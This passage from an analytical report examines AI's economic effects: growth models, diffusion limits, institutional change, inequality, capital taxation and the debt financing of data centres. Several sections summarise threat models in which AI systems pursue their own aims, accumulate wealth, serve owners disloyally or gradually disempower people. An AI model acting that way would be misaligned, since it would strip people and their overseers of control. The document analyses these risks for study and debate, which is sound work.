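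It matters to investors which row is right. In the middle row, where AI work has grown a hundredfold and nobody has retrained, human tasks take 92% of all spending, up from 10%, leaving 8% for the companies selling AI work. Although the economy is nine times as large, those companies earn about 16% less than the workers they replaced did. Retraining would change this by making human work less scarce. If ten times as many people did the remaining tasks, the same AI work would bring in about 28 times what the replaced workers earned.

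Jones and Tonetti think tasks are complements. The shrinking shares of farming and manufacturing support this view, since a sector whose product could easily replace others would tend to gain share as that product became cheaper. But firms can redesign a product to avoid an expensive step, as supermarkets did with self-service checkouts, so tasks may be easier to substitute over twenty years than over two.

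Even with complements, though, a tenfold rise in output is very large. It would take 116 years at 2% annual growth, and an economy that managed it in ten years would grow by 26% a year. Weak links limit output for as long as they last, but how fast output grows towards that limit depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks.

Jones and Tonetti estimate this speed from American data. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from then to 2023. If the historical pattern continues, they project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model would become infinite around 2060. In both cases automation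 produces ideas that lead to more automation, but income explodes only when the last weak links are gone. The projections rest on rough data. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

Critics have mostly disputed the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that even Jones's fastest case has growth of 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because automation will happen sooner than Jones allows. The two disagree about what AI will be able to do over the next fourteen years, and data from the 1950s can do little to settle that. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for investors to be less gloomy than the middle row suggests. In its model, AI accumulates data as it works and takes over further tasks fast enough to raise capital's share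 of income, even though the tasks are complements. The table assumes that 10% stays human, but in practice that share would probably shrink.

### Would AGI have any human weak links?

Shulman's reply to the Baumol argument relies on the same point as Cunningham's definition, that AGI leaves no essential tasks that only people can do. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire every human ability, and sees no reason why it couldn't. A company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

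Jones and Tonetti might not object, because growth explodes in their model once the last weak link is automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. So he and Shulman can agree about a world with AGI but disagree strongly about the years before it.

If the few tasks that AGI left to people made up 1% of the economy instead of 10%, the ceiling for complements with no retraining would be 100 times the starting output. Growth of 30% a year would take more than 17 years to reach it, so a small leftover matters little at first. But even if AI can do everything better than people, some jobs may remain for them, because patients may want a human nurse and the law may require a human judge. theahura's further claim, that it is almost a tautology that no jobs will remain in that case, is therefore mistaken.

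One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is Wiblin's point that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could plan its own introduction. It might not even need a new factory layout. *Lab vs. Life* notes that earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs, while AI might adapt itself to the job. A reader commenting under the article goes further, arguing that teenagers learn to drive with a few tens of hours of practice and graduates become fully productive in most jobs within a few years, so a machine with human abilities should manage the same. By this argument, self-driving cars took decades mainly because they were not good enough, rather than because working technology spreads slowly.

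Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of AI as a "drop-in" replacement for a worker, and they had good reason to be, given the unreliable systems of 2025. The commenter's argument is stronger for AGI, at least in desk work, because a firm that can absorb a new employee in months should be able to absorb a new program. Competition would help too, and *Lab vs. Life* suggests that some of it could come from companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. But a drop-in worker mainly saves wages, just as replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor mainly saved coal. The larger gains would still require owners and managers to change how the whole organisation works, and some of them would be deciding whether to abolish their own jobs.

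### The limits that would outlast incomplete AI

Several of the limits on how fast AI spreads exist because current AI cannot do everything a worker can. AGI would remove the problem of unreliable output and much of the need to train staff to use AI, since it would do the work itself. It would still have to learn the tacit knowledge that staff have never written down, but this would slow it only for about as long as it slows a capable new recruit, provided that colleagues are willing to explain things to a machine that may replace them.

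Physical construction would still take time. AGI might design a power station in an afternoon, but crews or robots would have to build it, and someone would have to build the robots first. Money can shorten this kind of delay, as it could have for the mills of North Carolina, but it has less effect on the time that biological processes take. A trial that checks whether a drug is still safe after five years takes five years, unless regulators come to accept a simulation instead.

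Trust also takes time, though AGI could earn it faster than any person. Ten thousand copies of an AI doctor would see as many patients in a day as one doctor sees in 27 years of working every day. A hospital could learn a lot from that day, especially about common conditions. But the copies would all have the same flaws, and some harm appears only years after treatment. Administrators who remember the sepsis tool would have reason to wait for the long-term results.

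Liability can remain an obstacle even after an AI has been shown to outperform doctors. When a treatment goes wrong, the patient needs someone to sue and the insurer needs to know whose mistake it was. A hospital might keep a doctor to sign off on the AI's decisions for that reason alone. Insurers could eventually cover the AI directly and base the premium on its record, but courts would first have to decide who pays when it fails.

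Of these bottlenecks, legal rules depend least on what AI can do. If the law reserves prescribing licences for people, software can't get one, however good a doctor it becomes. A legislature could repeal such a law in a week or keep it for a century, and the 45 years that factories took to electrify are little help in predicting how long it would last.

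## The view that AI would change the institutions that govern capital

Under both earlier views, whether investors hurry to install AI or legislators and licensing boards slow them down, shareholders still own the companies and courts still enforce the law. Samuel Hammond, the critic of the growth models, doubts that this arrangement could survive very fast growth. In his 2023 reply to Erdil and Besiroglu for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that growth which broke through regulation would mean "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change", because present institutions could not support so much economic activity. He compares such growth to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which could kill a person who would survive going from 0 to 60 in the same time.

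Hammond does not say whose property he has in mind, but he could mean land. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in under three years, and it would need sites for new power lines and factories. Owners and neighbours can now object to such projects. A government could lawfully override them by buying them out, so fast growth need not involve theft. But the government would have to settle these cases far faster than planning offices and courts do today, which would itself change how it governs.

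### Why firms and states have the shape they have

Hammond had explained his reasoning a few months earlier in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay series from the Foundation for American Innovation. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. A company could buy everything it needs from outside contractors, but it would have to find them, agree terms and check their work. Economists call these transaction costs. When they are high, a company does better to hire and supervise employees.

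Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. In principle, a factory and its neighbours could negotiate over who owns the air and what the factory should pay for dirtying it. But when there are thousands of neighbours, taxing the pollution is much easier for a government than negotiating is for them. If transaction costs help determine what firms, markets and states each do, a technology that cuts those costs will change how activities are divided among them.

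His historical evidence comes from the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, and the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials.

In that case cheaper monitoring made the state bigger. Hammond accepts that AI could do so again, by letting regulators enforce much more detailed rules. He still expects liberal governments to weaken relative to private organisations, which adopt AI faster and face fewer constitutional limits on its use. If AI made lie detection almost perfect, an American defendant could still refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment. The law also forbids employers to require lie detector tests, but an employer who secretly analysed a video of a worker's face would be hard to catch.

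*AI and Leviathan* uses ride-sharing as a small-scale example of such a shift. Cities used to control the quality of taxis through licences, while the apps do it by tracking trips and collecting ratings. According to its third part, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the responsibility for governing the market passed from a public commission to competing companies. However, those companies still have ordinary shareholders and go to ordinary courts. The example shows that technology can privatise regulation, which might even strengthen the owners of capital. Ownership itself would change only if the courts and tax offices went through a similar shift.

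### When anyone can file anything

In Hammond's scenario for the 2030s, AI changes the institutions that govern capital. It spreads through the economy while the American government hardly reforms. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses take more of their disputes to private arbitration, where an AI can read all the evidence and decide in an afternoon. AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs more complicated just as income shifts from wages to capital, so revenue falls and the tax authority can audit only a tiny share of returns. New medicines pile up awaiting approval from the drug regulator, and patients buy them on grey markets. After 2040, many cities give up their charters and become company towns.

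In a 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought, Hammond returned to the overloaded courts and regulators and discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on them. In computer security, this means sending a website so many requests that it stops working. Filings can overwhelm an office in the same way, even if each one is proper. Suppose planning officials must by law answer each objection to a new building, and they receive 50 a month. If AI lets every resident send a well-argued 40-page objection for free, the officials will either stop making decisions or stop reading the objections.

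Governments could also have an AI read the objections. Shulman expects AI to give governments unlimited cheap officials and everyone else cheap lawyers, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. Hammond's scenario therefore depends on governments adopting AI much more slowly than the people who write to them. He presents this scenario as the default outcome, and in the interview he discusses Estonia, which runs many public services online, as a model for doing better.

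### Institutions that need people

In Hammond's scenario, some people still control the machines, even if they are mostly rich. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in general could lose control without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why markets and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions cannot run without people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Cafés sell the coffee customers like because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ruins the workforce loses revenue,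 and police ordered to attack their own neighbours may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

AI that could replace people would remove the dependence on them in stages. Competition would push firms to leave decisions to AI, as Shulman also expects. Employers would also avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human workers. Young people who expected machines to take over an occupation would stop training for it, which would leave employers even less choice but to use AI. As wages fell as a share of the economy, a smaller share of it would serve ordinary households.

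The government would then get its money mainly from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. If machines also did the work of the police and army, rulers would have little to fear from mutiny or revolt.

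The outcome could be mild or terrible. In the mild case, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people would live well, but AI would make most economic decisions and more and more output would go to things no person wants. In the terrible case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Mass unemployment would not be enough to cause this, because the businesses would also have to keep buying land and energy for purposes that no human owner or government was able or willing to overrule.

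Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would shift the problem to the state rather than solve it. Households would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, while the companies could spend their growing profits on influencing that state.

### Would owning shares be enough?

People who lost their jobs but owned the machines would still have an income and a vote at shareholders' meetings. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither would keep them in charge for long. It compares human owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital, ran the state and could have financed the factories, but newcomers overtook them within one or two centuries.

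The essay gives several reasons. Factories were a new kind of capital, and owning farmland did little to prepare people to judge them. Most of the growth came from new firms, which outsiders found hard to invest in. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AIs that thought faster than any shareholder.

Newcomers could also dilute the original owners' share of the economy. If the owners lose 1% of their share in each "economic generation", they still have half of it after 69 generations. But the essay's guess is that incumbents today capture less than half of the value created. If the owners lost 50% each time, they would have under 1% left after seven generations, and fast growth would make those generations shorter.

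So far, though, the newcomers have always been human, so humanity as a whole loses nothing when a start-up founder overtakes an old family. The dilution argument applies to people in general only if AI systems can build up wealth of their own, and a commenter under the essay points out that the law does not recognise AI property rights. That gives people some protection, but an AI could still run a company that people only nominally owned.

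Another commenter argues that people would probably keep most of the capital if they can build AI that is both competitive and loyal, since owners can use AI too. In the comparison with the aristocracy, this would be as if an aristocrat with a tenth of the wealth also had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer. The disagreement is then entirely about whether AI managers would serve shareholders faithfully, and no one can settle that from the history of the aristocracy.

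That history is mixed. Ownership can outlast an economic upheaval, but it has not reliably preserved the owners' power. Some readers of the essay note that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. In Britain, property law survived industrialisation, and many landowners kept their estates but lost their hold on politics. In France and Russia, revolutionaries also took much of the land.

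### If the owners do stay in control

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, worry about the opposite case, in which property rights hold and a few people end up owning almost everything. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, because each new machine earned less than the last and raised wages. Once investors could also build AI workers, that correction would disappear.

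The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for American incomes would rise to about 0.75 even if every kind of wealth gained equally. It would probably go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house gains little from automation. Small savers also cannot easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

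Rapid growth would then widen the gap faster. Suppose one family reinvests 90% of its income from capital and another family 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the first fortune doubles relative to the second in about 48 years. At 30%, that takes less than ten years.

### Taxing capital that can leave

Governments could tax those who gain most from AI, but they would need a new way to do it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the maximum revenue from labour taxes, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital itself, at higher rates for larger fortunes, but investors can move their capital elsewhere.

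Investors can shift capital out of a high-tax country without shipping machines abroad. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing equipment where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5% return, or about a year and a half at 30%. Factories that need no local workforce could also go almost anywhere. An international agreement could stop this, but the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

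The economist Brian Albrecht raises another objection to the tax in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He argues that the features of AI that Trammell and Patel describe would make capital taxes terrible for workers, and he questions whether labour's share of income would fall to zero. His objection to the tax is strongest while many people still live on wages, and far fewer would with AGI.

Land and minerals cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income. Korinek and Lockwood expect the main source of revenue to become taxes on consumption, which are harder to escape because moving abroad is harder for people than making their next investment there. Either tax could support a high standard of living. If world output grew a hundredfold and natural resources still earned 5% of it, a tax that took all of that 5% would raise five times what the world produces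 today. But the resource tax would leave the other 95% of income untaxed, and owners who reinvested nearly everything would pay little consumption tax for many years. Mobile capital is therefore a bigger obstacle to limiting inequality than to keeping people out of poverty.

### Would a government that did not need its citizens still pay them?

Shulman thinks that present rates of redistribution would make everyone rich, and that democracies would redistribute even more. High taxes on wages and investment now discourage work and saving. He told 80,000 Hours that once natural resources limited growth, a government could auction the rights to them with hardly any such effect. He imagines a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year by working but receive $100 million from the state's resource income, and does not think a vote on redistributing that income would be close. Trammell and Patel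 agree that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work.

These arguments show that a government could afford to be generous, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether it would have any reason to be. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value much, including the disabled and the elderly. This is encouraging but far from a full test, because most voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and all of these countries still depend on human workers and soldiers.

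Oil states are a closer comparison. Shulman notes that Norway and Alaska share their oil revenue widely, while in some other places a small elite steals much of it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions already in place can survive a windfall. Shulman is much less hopeful about dictatorships. A dictator with robot police would not need the population for taxes or protection, and he fears that neglect, murder and torture would all become easier. Other countries could help by taking in people who wanted to leave, if the regime let them go.

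Citizens might be safer if they had some control over the capital as well as an income from it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, people can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A state investment fund adds a shareholder's vote, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, which would partly solve the problem of mobile capital. Giving shares directly to citizens removes the state as a middleman. The most extreme proposal is to give each citizen a switch that can shut down some valuable equipment, so people could withdraw machines from production much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

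People might also resist long before a government could ignore them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, and thinks that just expecting advanced AI could cause upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not organise to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion. Both could be right at different times. Resistance would have its best chance early, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders only while someone still needs them.

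### Who would control the AI?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about the future of AI often rest on unstated assumptions. In this dispute, the most important ones are about who controls the AI.

| Argument | What it assumes about control | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation (Hammond): private organisations take over the work of governments | AI does what its users want, and many people and companies have it | Governments adopt AI as fast as everyone else |
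| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions stop serving people | Each AI may follow its instructions, but nobody controls the combined effect | People secure lasting control while institutions still need them |
| *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*: human owners lose their share | AI systems can pursue their own long-term aims and accumulate wealth | AI stays loyal to its owners |
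| Trammell and Patel: a few owners end up with nearly everything | AI serves its owners, and states enforce their property rights | Countries agree on a tax on capital, or a state seizes it |
| 80,000 Hours (Shulman): redistribution makes everyone rich | Voters, or rulers willing to share, have authority over the AI economy | A small group commands the machines |

The last assumption depends heavily on the police and army. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that democracies avoid coups partly because many of the people whose help a plotter needs would refuse to take part. AI could replace those people. He would therefore build rules against joining a coup into the AI systems, require broad agreement across parties to change those rules, and let rival parties check that the systems obey them. America's Federal Election Commission includes members of both main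 parties for a similar reason. Shareholders would need such safeguards as much as voters would, because a share is worth little if the people who command the police can ignore a court that upholds the owner's rights.

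## Whether capital markets can finance the build-out

Who controls the machines matters only if somebody pays to build them, and the growth models leave out the possibility that lenders will refuse to finance them. The largest builders of data centres now spend more cash than they bring in and borrow much of the difference, so their bond sales give some evidence of how much investors are willing to lend.

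### The size of the bill

Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few American companies that build the largest data centres. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings, covers six of them: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. S&P expects their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027. That is nearly three times the 2025 figure, according to 冀 (2026) in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* ("When tech giants become shadow banks"), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

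Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the growth in capital spending. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the five companies other than SpaceX to reach $1 trillion a year in 2029, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. By the summer, the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* was that the same five would pass $1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

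The $1.3 trillion planned for 2027 is about 1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year, and some of that money will go on warehouses and rockets. Spending 14% of world output on AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, would take about $17 trillion a year. Funding the 2027 plans would therefore not show that investors could fund explosive growth, although a fast-growing economy would also give them much more income to invest.

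### From cash flow to debt

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that the planned investment would be too large for this and would require borrowing. They were writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, has since turned negative, with a reported outflow of $42.4 billion in the year to September. S&P expects negative free cash flow at all six companies in both 2026 and 2027, and no recovery until 2029.

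Bonds have filled part of the gap. The five largest issuers together sold about $35 billion of them a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Later figures from Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, add up to about $229 billion for the year so far, including bonds in foreign currencies (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*). Amazon accounts for $99 billion of this and Alphabet for $80 billion, while Microsoft has sold none.

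The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) reproduces a July 2025 forecast of how companies would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centres by the end of 2028. About $1.4 trillion was to come from the hyperscalers' own cash, $800 billion from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate bonds. Four companies have now sold more than $200 billion of bonds in eleven months.

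### Borrowing that stays off the books

Companies' published debt figures leave out much of the borrowing. Eren (2026) notes in *Building AI on credit* that companies are raising a growing share of the money off their balance sheets. Typically, a technology company and an investment fund set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which borrows the money, builds a data centre and rents it to the technology company. The rent repays the lenders, and the debt belongs to the vehicle.

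AI chips age quickly, so the technology company may want a short lease. The lenders then worry about what the data centre will be worth when the lease ends. To reassure them, the technology company can give a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference if the value falls below an agreed sum. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a digest of other publications, reports that Meta gave such a guarantee for $28 billion and recorded no liability for it. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they are economically much like debt.

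Companies can also borrow against their chips. Amazon reportedly plans a loan facility of up to $80 billion, secured by the hardware it buys. If Amazon defaulted, the lenders could seize the machines, but these would be worth less every month. Brill says that investors in AI projects now want faster repayment and prefer finished data centres to ones under construction.

A borrower without a good credit rating needs backing from a company that has one, often its own supplier. TeraWulf builds data centres, and Fluidstack, a start-up, rents space in them to serve large AI companies. Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's rent and receives shares in TeraWulf in return. In Ohio, a SoftBank company is building a data centre for OpenAI to rent. Nvidia will supply the chips, and it also backs a lease worth about $100 billion.

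Suppliers invest in their customers too. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the investment AI firms received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. For 46% of the investment between AI firms, by value, the two firms also traded with each other. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has in effect swapped chips for shares, and no outside customer has paid anything.

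Chip suppliers can have sensible reasons to finance the developers who buy from them. Frost and colleagues point out that a developer may need a guaranteed supply of chips, and a supplier may know more about the developer's prospects than any bank does. But outsiders may mistake the sales for independent demand. The IMF found that the market value of listed technology companies rose sharply after they announced deals with OpenAI and similar firms. The BIS also warned, according to Quartz (2026), that companies often disclose little about such deals and may pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

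### What lenders charge

A credit spread is the extra yield that a borrower pays above a government bond of the same length. Spreads should rise if investors are running out of money or patience. In late November, investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, still paid a spread of less than 0.8 percentage points. Companies outside the technology industry can borrow easily too. An S&P analyst says that worldwide corporate bond sales would still have grown by about 7% without high-tech firms.

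Brill also finds the hyperscalers' finances stronger than their borrowing suggests. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. Brill's employer may own some of the debt. The comparison also makes the borrowers look stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the accounting charge for assets wearing out. Depreciation is high for companies that buy many short-lived chips, so earnings that exclude it are a poor guide to whether the chips are paying for themselves.

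Investors have become choosier about the hyperscalers, whose spreads widened between September 2025 and July 2026. Brill cites Oracle, whose spread rose when its financing needs began to raise questions. John Queen, a fund manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that some bonds rated AA or A trade as if they were rated BBB or even BB, which is below investment grade. On October 30, S&P changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative. It expects Meta's spending to stay high and its free cash flow to stay negative, and sees limited scope for Meta to make money from AI. A negative outlook means a downgrade is possible, but Meta has kept its rating.

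BIS's *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026) found that renewed worries about inflation had raised borrowing costs most for low-rated borrowers and some AI-linked ones. But these companies can still raise money. According to a fund manager whom 冀 quotes, AI infrastructure accounts for 20% of the high-yield bonds (those of companies rated below investment grade) sold in 2026, up from 5% in 2025.

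Higher spreads may do little to slow the companies that can pay them. Queen asks whether a company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% would care about an extra half or full percentage point of interest. The clerks' employer would not have cared, because its best project was worth doing at any cost of capital below 62.5%.

A shortage of buyers for hyperscalers' bonds could matter more than the yield the companies must pay. Many funds limit how much of any one company's debt they may hold, and a fund at its limit cannot buy more at any yield. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). If their share keeps growing, more funds will reach their limits. Regulators could also restrict bank lending. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From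 AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) recommends that banks hold more capital against lending to AI and other risky sectors, and that regulators cap such lending.

So far, finance has affected who builds data centres more than whether they get built. Alphabet can borrow $80 billion in a year on its own credit, while Fluidstack needs Alphabet's backing to get data centres financed.

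### How one failure could spread

If a chip supplier guarantees an AI developer's lease on a large data centre and the developer cannot pay, the supplier must pay the landlord just as it loses a customer. Any shares it holds in the developer lose value at the same time. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) call this "wrong-way risk", because the supplier's investments fall just when the revenue it expected from them is in doubt.

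The loss then reaches the lenders. If the data centre belongs to a special purpose vehicle, the vehicle may be unable to refinance its loans when they fall due. The private credit funds and insurers that lent to it lose money, and the banks that gave it credit lines may too. After that, they demand stricter terms from the next borrower, even if its project is sound. Construction slows, chip orders fall, and other AI companies that were counting on those orders look weaker too.

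Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, mainly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into AI firms with weaker finances. In return, the firms promised them $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Stan reports that a handful of firms made most of these promises. Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, reports that OpenAI alone has promised its suppliers about $1.15 trillion over the next decade, including $300 billion to Oracle.

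Official concern about the risks grew during 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate in January, and the IMF still called them contained in April, when the hyperscalers' free cash flow was high. By October, with cash flow falling fast, the IMF ranked an AI-led fall in markets among the three main dangers to the financial system. It also estimated that in a severe global downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. That test covers every kind of loan, so it measures how well banks could withstand a crash rather than how likely AI is to cause one.

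Large companies with other income would limit the damage. Alphabet and Amazon could write off a failed investment and go on selling advertising and cloud services. A developer whose only business is AI has no other income to absorb a loss, and neither does a financing vehicle with a single tenant. High interest rates could hurt both even if nobody defaults. Mark Zandi, chief economist at the rating agency Moody's, warned in an interview that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stay this high for more than a quarter or two.

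### What the machines must earn

Whether the lenders get their money back depends on how much customers will pay for AI. Suppose that companies spend $1.3 trillion on assets that last *n* years and then become worthless. To return *r* a year to the people who funded them, the assets must bring in

*R* = $1.3 trillion × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

every year, after electricity, staff and other running costs. The formula is the same one that sets the payments on a mortgage. With a life of five years and a return of 10%, the answer is $343 billion.

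| Life of the assets | 6% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $486 billion | $523 billion | $569 billion |
| 5 years | $309 billion | $343 billion | $388 billion |
| 7 years | $233 billion | $267 billion | $312 billion |

Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $45 billion a year, while shortening the life from five years to three adds $180 billion. The investment's success therefore depends less on interest rates than on how long a chip stays useful, which nobody knows for sure. The IMF calculates that the hyperscalers' accounts imply an average life of about seven years for all their equipment and buildings, but says that advanced chips could become obsolete within two. If the average turned out to be three years, the hyperscalers' operating profit would fall by more than 9 percentage points of revenue. If they borrowed to replace what had worn out,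 their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion.

The $343 billion a year covers only one year's spending. If the companies spend $1.3 trillion every year, then after five years they will own five sets of assets, and AI will have to bring in about $1.7 trillion a year after running costs. That is nearly as much as the five largest companies now take in from everything they sell. S&P earlier estimated that those five would spend $750 billion in 2026, or 38% of their revenue, which implies total revenue of about $2 trillion.

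Revenue is far below that level today. Moody's reports that spending on computing and infrastructure greatly exceeds what AI applications earn, according to 冀. Some of today's revenue also comes from AI developers spending money their suppliers gave them. S&P's forecasts assume that sales will accelerate from 2028 while spending growth slows. CFO Dive quotes two analysts at S&P's sister company, S&P Global Market Intelligence, who think the main risk is that firms are borrowing before returns have justified the investment.

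The $1.7 trillion target looks much easier for AGI to meet. Workers around the world earn very roughly half of world output, or $60 trillion a year, and the target is less than 3% of that. But if AI did each job for a tenth of the wage, it would have to replace $17 trillion worth of human work, more than a quarter of the world total, to give its funders their 10%. Running costs would raise the figure further.

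### Why the funders might not profit

Competition could push the price of computing power too low to cover the cost of building data centres. Once a data centre is built, the construction money is already spent, so its owner is better off selling computing power at any price above running costs than leaving the machines idle. If companies have built more capacity than customers want at a price that covers construction, they will undercut one another.

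Progress in hardware has a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If chip rents fall at the same rate, a five-year-old chip has to compete with new ones that do the same work for a quarter of the price. The $1.3 trillion of assets would then have to earn about $527 billion in their first year, because they could earn only about $174 billion in their fifth. Lenders therefore have good reason to ask for early repayment.

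Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the companies that develop AI more than those that own data centres. A developer that has spent billions training a model cannot charge much for it if a free one is nearly as good. Running the free model still takes chips and electricity, so data centres still have customers. Zandi thinks that competition from open models is slowly reducing AI companies' profits, and that the pressure is moving along the supply chain.

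Companies may invest even if they foresee all this. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* describes a study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, in which firms race for a few dominant positions and commit too much. As an invented example, suppose five firms can each spend $100 billion on a contest whose winner gains $300 billion. If each firm thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it expects to gain $120 billion and enters. Together they spend $500 billion to win $300 billion. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that a race to commit early through debt and circular deals adds to the danger.

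This seems to conflict with Restrepo's model, in which almost all the extra income from AGI goes to the owners of computing power. The difference is how easily companies can build more of it. If chip factories or power supplies cannot expand fast enough for competition to bring returns down, computing power stays scarce, which slows the spread of AGI and lets owners charge nearly as much as the human work it replaces would cost. The IMF reports that connecting a data centre to the grid can take two to seven years, so companies that already have connections may earn high returns long after the overall market has overbuilt.

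### What a crash would leave behind

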